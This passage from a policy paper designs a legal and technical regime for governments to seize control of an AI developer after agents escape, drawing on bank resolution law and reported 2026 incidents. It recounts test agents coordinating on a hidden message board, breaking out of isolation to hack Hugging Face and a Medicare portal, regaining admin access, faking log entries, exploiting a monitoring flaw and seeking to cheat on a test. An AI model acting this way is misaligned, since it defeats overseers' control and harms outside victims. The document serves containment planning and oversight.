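In Britain, the *Prudential regulation* part of the Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Bank to keep its resolution work operationally independent of its supervisory work, and to publish a statement of how it does so. According to that statement, the Bank's Resolution Directorate has its own staff, and no panel may hear a disputed supervisory case and a disputed resolution case at the same time. The separation does not extend to the governor, who heads the whole Bank and chairs the committee responsible for supervision.

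The EU has gone furthest by giving supervision and resolution to different institutions, the ECB and the SRB. *What needs to be done to improve the efficiency of the resolution* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, credits the European framework with handling individual bank failures. But it finds the framework less efficient than those of other major jurisdictions, partly because of its cumbersome decision procedures and detailed coordination rules.

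There is little evidence on whether separating resolution from supervision makes authorities act sooner. Baudino, Sánchez and Walters (2021), in *Institutional arrangements for bank resolution*, reviewed 16 jurisdictions and found that the two functions were in one agency, in separate agencies, together in a central bank, or split among several bodies. They want resolution to be operationally independent under any arrangement, but a survey of arrangements can't show which one works faster. In 2018 the Bank of England's internal evaluators looked for ways to help the two sides work together. They also concluded that the Bank had separated the two functions effectively, but this doesn't show that the separation changed any decision.

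The American bank failures of 2023 allow a rough comparison, because the FDIC was the main federal supervisor of Signature and First Republic but not of Silicon Valley Bank. Final preparation took one to four days at all three, and both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve later admitted they should have pressed the banks harder. Three sudden runs can't show whether separating resolution from supervision helps. Separation is a sensible precaution, but the EU's rule that the SRB may step in after three days probably does more, because a supervisor that waits can lose the decision to the SRB.

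### Three conflicts at an AI authority

An AI testing body can have the same reason as a bank supervisor to delay a finding. Suppose UK AISI tested Calder's model in the spring and found no sign that its agents would leave their test environment. Certifying a loss of control in the autumn would also reveal that the test had missed something. Staff who did not work on the earlier test should therefore assess the incident. The temptation to delay is another reason to let the resolution authority make the finding if the testers have not.

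A second conflict arises if the body also has to promote the industry. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business, and Mehta notes that in 2025 the government redirected the unit, then called CAISI, towards standards and innovation. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors until Congress split it in 1974, after critics complained that it put promotion first. An AI authority should have no duty to promote the industry, and the minister who authorises a takeover should not also be responsible for trade or industrial growth.

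The government may also want the model for itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments regulate AI companies while depending on them for their operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. A model that finds flaws in software would be valuable to an intelligence service, whereas a bank's receiver can do little with the bank's loans except collect or sell them. Intelligence and military agencies should therefore not run the authority or choose what the model does. But they should not be excluded completely, because they employ some of the people who know best how to protect the weights from foreign spies.

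### Abuse by the state

Mehta treats the regulator itself as a possible threat, which he says AI proposals rarely do. The coordinator he proposes could use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities, force them to cooperate with intelligence services, demand hidden access to their systems or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. He cites recent reversals in American AI policy as evidence that a government's goals may not align with safety. A reporting system that developers join voluntarily could also pass intact to a later, more hostile government.

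He proposes several safeguards, which he says would reduce the danger without removing it. He designed them for a body that receives reports, and they would work less well for one that can seize weights.

| Mehta's safeguard | Would it work after a seizure? |
|---|---|
| Legal limits on the use of reported data, with penalties | Only if the limits also cover running the model, and outsiders can see when it runs |
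| Reports that leave out weights, user data and trade secrets | No, because the authority would hold all of these |
| An oversight board with seats for developers and civil society, and public reports on data access | In part, but rival developers could profit from the takeover and should not sit on the board |
| Court review of major decisions | Yes, if the judge can order the authority to stop |
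| Laws that expire unless the legislature renews them | In part, because expiry would not recall a copied model and could interrupt a takeover |

The authority cannot avoid having the weights, so the law should limit what any one official can do with them. The weights could stay encrypted at the developer's site, with the authority holding one part of the key and a court-appointed monitor holding another. The computing supplier would send its records of every use directly to the monitor. The law would allow officials to run the model only to test it, contain the incident or serve existing customers, and would make it a crime to give a copy to another agency.

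This arrangement would stop an official from secretly using the model, but not a government willing to ignore the court and order the supplier to hide the records. If lawmakers think this is likely, they have a strong argument against creating the authority at all, or for giving it power only to shut systems down.

### Courts, compensation and reports in bank law

Bank law lets owners sue, but usually too late to stop a takeover. An American national bank has 30 days to ask a court to remove its receiver. Otherwise the courts generally can't restrain the FDIC while it acts within its powers as receiver. Under the EU directive, a court that annuls a national authority's decision must generally leave a completed sale in place if undoing it would hurt a buyer who acted in good faith. The owners can then claim only money. British owners can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether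 a decision was lawful. These limits on legal challenges protect depositors and give buyers the confidence to agree to a purchase over a weekend.

Compensation follows the "no creditor worse off" rule. Shareholders and creditors should receive at least what they would have received if the bank had gone into ordinary insolvency, and in the EU the resolution fund pays any difference. Deloitte made this comparison after Banco Popular's sale. Former owners argued that Deloitte was not independent because it had also valued the bank before the sale. The SRB decided in 2020 that it owed them nothing, and the EU's General Court rejected their challenges in 2023.

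The rule fits a solvent AI developer badly, because its owners would not otherwise have faced insolvency. A fairer comparison is with the same company under a lawful order to stop its dangerous agents. If Calder would have been worth $90 billion under such an order and the authority returns it worth $80 billion, the owners should receive $10 billion. Compensation should not be based on the $150 billion that Calder might have been worth before anyone knew about the break-ins. These figures are invented, and real valuers would disagree widely about the company's value under the order, so the court should choose the valuer.

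Legislatures mostly review a takeover after it happens. Under Title II, the Treasury Secretary must notify congressional leaders within 24 hours, and the FDIC must report to Congress within 60 days. The FDIC's inspector general audits the receivership every six months. The Bank of England must report on a bridge bank each year, and the SRB answers to the European Parliament and the European Court of Auditors. An AI authority should report monthly and present technical details in a closed session, because six months is long enough to train or copy a model.

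### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and sell them on to investors with a guarantee. They support about 70 per cent of American home loans, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). In September 2008 the new Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) put both companies into conservatorship to stop them collapsing. The FHFA already supervised them, so it became both supervisor and conservator. The law set no end date for the conservatorship, which has lasted 18 years.

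FindLaw's *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* describes what happened to the shareholders. The Treasury supplied capital in return for a 10 per cent dividend, but the companies had to borrow more from the Treasury to pay it. In August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the companies' dividend with a claim on nearly all their profits. Two weeks earlier, both agencies had received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits were larger than the dividend. In 2013 the companies paid $130 billion instead of the $19 billion they would have owed under the old terms. By the end of 2022 the extra payments totalled $151.2 billion.

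The courts could do little to prevent this. The 2008 law forbids them to "restrain or affect" the conservator's work and lets the FHFA act in its own interests as well as the companies'. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FHFA could reasonably have thought the change served the public, and so had acted within its powers. But shareholders could still claim damages for breach of contract, and in 2023 a jury found in their favour. According to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026), an appeals court upheld the $812 million award on 24 July 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review* reports that the court refused a rehearing in October.

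The jury made its award 11 years after the change, and the appeal took another three. The $812 million award equals about half of 1 per cent of the extra payments. That comparison slightly overstates the injustice, because the jury was compensating shareholders for a fall in the value of their shares, which might have been worthless without the Treasury's money. Even so, a conservator that can take $151 billion and pay back less than $1 billion has little financial reason to respect the owners.

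The conservatorship has also become a policy tool. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump told the companies to buy mortgage bonds, and that the FHFA then raised the limits enough to allow roughly $170 billion more than he had asked for. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Targets Mortgage Insurance, Manufactured Housing, and Title Insurance* describes an executive order of 22 October 2026 that invites the FHFA to use the companies in a trial scheme to reduce borrowers' insurance costs. Making mortgages cheaper may be a good aim, but it is unrelated to the emergency of 2008.

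Bill Pulte, the FHFA's director, made himself chairman of both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though federal law bars the director from holding any position at either company. The FHFA maintains that he has the authority. In June 2026 Trump also made him acting director of national intelligence, which Trump called "not a permanent position" (Delouya 2026, *Trump administration’s plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*). If the head of an AI resolution authority also held that post, a seized developer's model and the intelligence services would be under one person.

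The White House removed the acting inspector general, the FHFA's internal watchdog, in late 2025, according to CBS News' *Protective detail requested for housing official*. In October 2026, Pulte announced deep cuts to the inspector general's budget while the office was reportedly investigating him, according to Mother Jones' *Bill Pulte said he was cracking down on fraud* (2026). Pulte says the office costs more than comparable offices do, relative to their agencies' spending.

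Ending the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has become harder over time. The Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group, puts the Treasury's claim at $400 billion in early 2026, when the companies had a net worth of $179 billion and needed $328 billion to meet their capital rules. A careless exit could also raise mortgage rates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 October that the administration would tackle ownership "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). The takeover kept mortgage lending going in 2008, but the government has since had no deadline for giving the companies back.

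### Appointment, dismissal and return of control

The rules below are original analysis. The head of an AI authority should need the legislature's approval and serve a single fixed term, like the five-year term of the SRB's chair. The law should bar the head from holding any other government post or any position at a company the authority has taken over. Mehta would also require officials to wait before joining a developer and to disclose private meetings. Both rules suit an authority that deals with so few companies.

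Protecting the authority's head from dismissal is harder in the United States. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The same day the court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, stay in her job while her case continues. The vote was 5–4, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An American AI authority probably could not rely on the Federal Reserve's special treatment.

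Congress would therefore have to put the main safeguards outside the authority. The court's monitor should stay in place if the president dismisses the authority's head, and Congress, not the authority, should set the inspector general's budget. British and EU lawmakers, who can still restrict the grounds for dismissing the head, should limit them to incapacity or serious misconduct.

Each takeover should end after six months unless a judge finds that the danger continues. The judge should be able to extend it only once, for another six months, and anything longer should require a vote of the legislature. Bank law already sets deadlines for bridge banks and Title II receiverships, so a takeover need not be open-ended. A strict deadline could force the authority to return a company before it is safe, and the owners might simply wait for the date. The law should therefore let the judge keep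 a particular model sealed after the rest of the company is returned.

Within 30 days of taking over, the authority should give the judge a list of conditions for returning control. At Calder these might be that engineers have accounted for every agent, that the company alone controls its accounts, and that outside testers have tried and failed to break in. Once Calder meets them, the authority should have to return control, even if officials still find the company useful. The government could recover its loan, interest and costs, but it should not take shares or a part of the profits. It should also delete any copies of the weights. Officials, like a dismissed engineer, cannot prove that they kept nothing, so the monitor should prevent them from taking an unencrypted copy off the site at any point during the takeover.

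## Technical tasks in taking control of an AI developer

A court's monitor can stop officials from taking a copy of the weights only if someone knows where every copy is. In July 2026 OpenAI had to lock away one of its research models. After three days its teams reported that the model had been shut down, but six days later they found another version still running. Officials arriving at Calder on a Saturday evening would know far less about its systems than the teams that built OpenAI's model knew about theirs, and some managers might not help them.

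### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI locked the model away because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking an internal test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure that ability in full. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have been looking for a way to cheat on the test.

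OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August, with these dates:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows a server failure; staff take the server offline, save its storage and cancel the agents' credentials |
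| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 23 July | Staff report the model family shut down and its weights locked |
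| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise it as the work of its own agents, and did so partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

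In the most instructive of these, the alert of 27 June, staff correctly worked out that test agents were using an improvised message board but let the test continue. No rule required them to stop it. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, had warned that there were no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI has since adopted a threshold. It expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

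OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and the outside investigators did not check it. OpenAI had limited them to the agents' behaviour, which excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage and OpenAI's own response.

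### Learning of an incident

An authority can't begin any of its tasks until it hears that something has gone wrong. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the following weeks from documents the government gave parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

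The e-mail went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told the institute. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patient records, so the delay did little harm this time.

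OpenAI said it waited from August to September because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI should have notified those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI learned of the breach only because it was reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face incident, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. An authority that relied on developers to report their own incidents would not have learned of this breach during the summer.

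Live monitoring helps, but it can fail. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. At Calder, though, notice after 48 hours would arrive on Monday morning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in October METR and Redwood disclosed a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

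The authority therefore needs its own sources of information. Developers' monitoring systems should send it severe alerts automatically, and computing suppliers and victims should be able to report to it directly. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* suggests that developers, cloud providers and companies that deploy AI in risky settings keep formal escalation routes, and these could lead to the authority's duty desk. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. If one body had received both companies' reports, it might have linked them before 20 July.

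Someone also has to be on duty at all hours to read the reports; the Medicare e-mail sat unread for almost 36 hours. The authority must be able to search a developer's records itself. OpenAI's review of past incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, so the authority would have to run such a search on the developer's own computers.

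### Published emergency plans

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. Much of the later work is about how to define the seriousness of an incident. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) grades incidents by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses numbered warning levels, with level 5 meaning that corrective measures no longer work.

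In July, persistence would have been a more useful measure than severity. OpenAI's staff cancelled the agents' access on 5 July, and three days later agents found another way out. No outside company had yet suffered serious damage, so a scale based on severity alone might have rated the incident as minor. But agents had escaped again after staff tried to stop them, which was a much stronger reason to shut down the test than the damage so far.

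China has gone further than most countries in writing official instructions. Its national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and the government classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. In the United States, RAND has run "Day After AGI" exercises in which participants play senior National Security Council officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Such exercises are good practice for the minister who authorises a takeover, but the engineers who enter the building need a different kind.

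### The first hours

By the time the takeover of Calder begins, the temporary hold has cut the affected machines off from the internet. The authority's engineers should first take the administrator accounts away from everyone who has them, because anyone who keeps one can undo the rest of the work.

A small team creates new accounts from clean laptops and disables the old ones. It then replaces the signing keys, the secrets that servers use to recognise a genuine login. The team needs Calder's top-level account with each supplier, engineers who specialise in login systems, and a few Calder employees who know which services will break when a key changes.

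In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, closed 311 storage areas used for messages and ended six programs that the agents had started. The day before, agents running on a different model had found key material left over from the earlier activity and made themselves administrators again. If a team deletes accounts but leaves the old keys valid, agents could regain access in the same way. But changing every key at once may cut off the hospitals or lock out the team. The team should also bring its own phones. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's internal messaging system, and agents at Calder might be able to read the responders' plans.

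The team must also stop the suspect agents. Switching a machine off is quick, but it erases the working memory, which may hold the only record of what an agent was doing. The team should instead isolate the machine, freeze it, copy its memory and disk, and then shut it down. Forensic specialists are used to doing this on a few machines, but with several hundred agents, the supplier's engineers would have to do it in bulk. If an agent is causing serious harm, the team should switch the machine off immediately and accept the loss of evidence. Some of the copies will contain model weights, so the team must guard them as closely as the original weights.

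Agents may also tamper with the records. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions and found faked entries in more than 7 per cent of them. All the fakes were small experiments and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that agents altered some of the logs they could reach, although the team never saw them change the originals. METR could not rule out that agents had edited the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had gained control of the machines it was on a day earlier.

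The best way to protect the developer's logs is to send them continuously to storage that neither agents nor employees can overwrite. The authority must arrange this before an incident. Some evidence will also be on other companies' machines. OpenAI's agents, for example, had kept files in a customer's account at another company, and OpenAI arranged for the public files there to be preserved as well as taken down.

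During a training run, software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that stage. Stopping the run abruptly loses all work since the last checkpoint, so engineers lose little if they stop just after a save. But letting the run continue may be worse, because models practise tasks as agents during training and can misbehave then too. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in training runs in May. In one run that helped produce the research model, OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply as training went on.

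### The first days

Once the agents have stopped, the authority has to find every copy of the weights. Any AI company accumulates copies, because training saves checkpoints, every group of machines that serves customers needs a copy, and researchers make altered versions for experiments. For this search, the authority needs storage engineers, people who worked on the training runs, and investigators who can question former employees and outside partners.

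The team should start with Calder's register of copies, but compare it with records that Calder did not write. The version that OpenAI's staff missed handled little traffic, so a search for busy machines could easily overlook one like it. Suppliers' bills are a better guide, since rented processors usually cost money even when idle. The team should visit any processors on the bills that the register doesn't account for.

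The team then moves one copy of each model to restricted storage, deletes the others and changes the encryption keys. OpenAI did much the same, but then METR's investigators could not query the locked model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They could read what the agents had done but could not test how the model would behave in other circumstances. An authority should keep one copy that testers can run on isolated machines.

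The search may also show that a person or an AI agent has already sent a copy of the weights elsewhere. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. For the latter, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI system has fewer things to attack. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. If Calder's weights are running on unknown machines abroad, the authority can still secure the company, but it should put more of its effort into warning likely victims.

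Meanwhile, hospitals and banks would still need the developer's service. Engineers who specialise in keeping large online services running would build a clean copy of it on machines the agents never touched, probably with an older model and without tools. They would need spare computing power, the serving software, and a list of critical customers with a contact at each who can be reached at night. The authority could restore access in steps, beginning with hospitals and limiting how many requests each customer can send. Moving too slowly would leave doctors without a system they rely on, but copying the old set-up without checking it may also copy the agents' hidden accounts.

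OpenAI reports that the July incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. The agents had been working in a separate research environment, and OpenAI could shut down much of it without consulting customers such as hospitals. Calder ran research and customer services on the same machines. Services Australia also had an easier choice, because it could take a statistics portal offline without interrupting anyone's treatment.

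### The first weeks

Once the company is stable, the authority has to reconstruct what happened and decide which models are safe to run. METR's investigation at OpenAI gives an idea of the effort involved, although it was narrow and the company cooperated. Three people spent six days there, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of AI computing, which OpenAI provided free. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to read, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would have to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause.

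The three investigators could not read that much, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, including an early chart that left out a large amount of data. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it could not rule out being misled by them. An authority should use models from a different developer and have people check a random sample of the findings against the original records. It should run those models on isolated machines, so that neither the evidence nor Calder's trade secrets reach a competitor.

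The investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They could not search its systems and had to ask for data, and the first set they received covered only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. A receiver with the developer's own legal rights would not have these difficulties, but it would need staff who knew what to look for.

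Testing a model is difficult because the result depends on the software around it. In early experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into systems outside its assigned task could fall below 1 per cent of the baseline when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's coding product. A pass or fail therefore applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and monitoring. Testers should examine the exact combination that the hospitals will use, and test it again after any change. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use, as Somani and colleagues note, so the authority should keep monitoring a model after it passes.

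The testers will need experience of getting models to misbehave, full access to the weights and a very secure place to work. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, and if the authority let an agent escape during testing, it would have caused the harm it was created to prevent. The testers also need to avoid wrong results, because passing a dangerous model puts it back into service and failing a safe one can destroy much of the company's value, for which the owners may claim compensation.

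### Restart, transfer or deletion

OpenAI has tried two kinds of restart. In one, it resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken control of a server. Staff had closed the routes they knew about, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The day after the restart, agents were on the internet again.

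The second restart was more careful. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had also found several weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

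A developer can therefore stop its most important work and restart it within weeks, which is encouraging for anyone planning a takeover. However, OpenAI itself decided when it was ready. At Calder, outside testers should repeat the escape attempt after the repairs, and the authority should restart one service at a time, as OpenAI did with the work it had suspended after July. The authority should keep a working stop command for each service and test it before letting customers back in.

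If the owners can't safely take the company back, a buyer will need more than the model's weights. It will also need the software that runs the model, the filters and monitoring around it, and enough of the staff to operate them. Without these, the buyer would have a system that nobody has tested. Security engineers should inspect the buyer's site first, then send the weights encrypted and release the key only after tests at the site have succeeded. A hurried sale could leave the old owner with a working copy of the model, or leave hospitals that rely on the model with a service the new owner can't repair.

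The authority can delete an encrypted model by destroying every copy of its key, which makes all the encrypted files unreadable. It must still find and erase any unencrypted copies, including those in backups and in the frozen machines it kept as evidence. It also has to decide what to do with models derived from the one it is deleting. OpenAI stopped both its research model and the models derived from it, and another developer may have trained several products on a dangerous model's answers. The engineers would need a record of which of Calder's models were derived from which others before deleting anything.

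### Time limits for each task

The time limits below are original analysis. All but the first run from the moment of takeover, and they assume that the authority has an accurate register and has practised at the company. The limit for locking the weights is three days, which is how long OpenAI's staff took before they discovered the version they had missed.

| Task | Skills and access | Time limit |
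|---|---|---|
| Cut off affected machines and protect the logs | Network and forensic engineers; the computing supplier's controls | 1 hour from the start of the hold |
| Take over administrator accounts and replace signing keys | Login and cloud specialists; top-level supplier accounts; a few of the developer's staff | 6 hours |
| Freeze, copy and stop suspect agents | Forensic specialists and the supplier's engineers | 6 hours, or at once if an agent is causing serious harm |
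| Pause training runs at a checkpoint | Engineers who know the developer's training software | 12 hours |
| Restore hospital and other essential services on clean machines | Service-reliability engineers; spare computing power; customer contacts | 24 hours for hospitals, 3 days for the rest |
| Find and lock every copy of the weights | Storage engineers and investigators; suppliers' bills and the register | 3 days, with a second search by day 10 |
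| Reconstruct what the agents did | Investigators and machine-learning researchers; complete logs; a separate AI model for analysis | First findings in 1 week, full account in 3 months |
| Test each model in the form in which it will run | Model testers with access to the weights; isolated machines | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Restart, transfer or delete each model | Outside testers, security engineers and staff who know how the models are related | Before the six-month limit, unless a judge extends it |

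## Finding the people, facilities and computing power

Most people who could replace Calder's signing keys or trace stray copies of its model weights work for an AI developer or a cloud company. A resolution authority could hire its own specialists, borrow them from national laboratories, keep private firms on standby, or direct the developer's employees. Governments already use all four methods in other fields.

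| Source of skill | Working precedent | Cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | The FDIC's two resolution divisions | About $246 million a year | Government pay, and skills that fade between takeovers |
| National laboratories | The US Nuclear Emergency Support Team | Roughly $400–500 million a year for the wider programme it belongs to | Few people who have run a commercial AI service |
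| Private firms on standby | The FDIC's contractors for bank failures | $174 million in the 2026 budget | Conflicts of interest, and other clients in the same crisis |
| The developer's employees | Staff of the failed banks in 2023 | Normal wages plus retention pay | They can resign |

The authority needs permanent staff at least to run the duty desk and hold the keys, because somebody neutral has to do both jobs from the first hour. The other sources could supply extra people once a takeover begins.

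Private firms are useful only if their contracts are ready beforehand, which the FDIC did not always manage. Since 1990, American law has required tanker operators in American waters to arrange for clean-up companies before any spill. An AI law could similarly make each developer pay a retainer to an incident-response company that the authority has approved. But few companies have the skills, and many of those sell services to developers. For example, when Anthropic chose Accenture in September 2026 as its first outside evaluator with a team inside Anthropic, the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

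### How the energy laboratories work

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and outside organisations run 16 of them. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment and decides what work it wants, while a university, company or joint venture employs the scientists and manages the site. The department reimburses the operator's costs and pays it a fee that depends partly on performance. Triad, a joint venture of two universities and the research organisation Battelle, runs Los Alamos this way.

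The department can therefore replace the management without losing the laboratory. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste burst in an underground store because Los Alamos had packed it badly, and the store closed for nearly three years. The department later invited competing bids for the contract, and Triad took over in 2018, keeping most of the staff. The accident also shows that contractors can make serious mistakes on a public site.

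The Nuclear Emergency Support Team draws on scientists from several laboratories who have ordinary jobs and take turns on call. They practise together and can fly to a suspected nuclear device at short notice. An AI team could work the same way, with its members spending the rest of their time testing models.

The laboratories also have guarded sites, staff with security clearances and some of the world's fastest computers. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer, so a laboratory has held a frontier developer's weights before. But a laboratory might not be able to run another developer's service. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Adapting software from one family to another can take weeks, and hospitals need their service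 back within a day. The authority should therefore reserve spare machines from the developer's own suppliers and use the laboratories for testing and for storing sealed weights.

### Pay and hiring rules

Most federal specialists are on a general pay scale capped at $197,200 in 2026. Congress has exempted some agencies, including the FDIC, which sets its own pay. Others have special schemes, and the scale does not cover contractors at the national laboratories.

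| Employer | Pay for specialists |
|---|---|
| Most federal agencies | Up to $197,200 |
| Federal posts with critical-pay approval | Up to $253,100, or more with the president's consent |
| Homeland Security's cyber service | Up to about $380,000 in limited cases |
| National laboratory contractors | Government reimburses up to about $670,000 a person (2025), with possible exceptions for scientists |
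| UK AISI, technical posts | About £65,000 to £145,000 in job advertisements |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, research engineers | Base pay of roughly $300,000 to $500,000 in job advertisements, plus shares |

Share-based pay is the biggest obstacle to competing with AI developers for staff. Press reports put OpenAI's at an average of about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. No government will match that, so an authority has to recruit people who want public work or have already made their money. It could also borrow staff through a federal programme that lets agencies take people from universities, national laboratories and some non-profits for up to four years, though the programme doesn't cover employees of private companies.

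OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal AI law would give CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, the hiring rules of the government's semiconductor programme. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that these rules speed up hiring but leave the pay gap in place. She also thinks a credible testing body will have to hire from the developers, so it needs rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods. Special pay also takes time to arrange. Congress authorised the Homeland Security scheme in 2014, but the department did not open it until 2021.

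### When the staff threaten to leave

Even with well-paid staff, the authority would arrive at Calder knowing less about its systems than the people who built them. This is the central weakness of any plan to take over an AI developer. A similar problem has already defeated a company's own board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Late the following Tuesday, the company announced an agreement for Altman to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

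A receiver at Calder would have the same powers as that board and could lose them in practice just as quickly. The authority would have some advantages, because it could publish its evidence, whereas OpenAI's directors explained very little, and a judge would have reviewed the decision. But employees might also have more to lose. In 2023 the dispute put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A government takeover would probably stop share sales for months.

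AI agents may have made the remaining employees harder to replace. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes an internal Anthropic study, which found that by August 2026 agents worked about six times as many hours as the employees directing them, and 19 times as many in the research departments. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a person's. But if Calder's research departments had the same ratio as Anthropic's and the authority stopped every agent in them, they would lose 95 per cent of their working hours. The remaining employees would have to do work themselves that they had long delegated, on systems that some of them had never examined closely.

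Retention pay is the quickest remedy, and it worked at the bridge banks in 2023. OpenAI employees earned an average of about $375,000 in shares every 90 days in 2025. Replacing those shares for 200 key people would cost $75 million for 90 days, and paying twice as much to 500 people would cost $375 million. The authority should hold back part of the money until employees have handed over their work, and pay nothing extra to anyone who helped conceal the incident.

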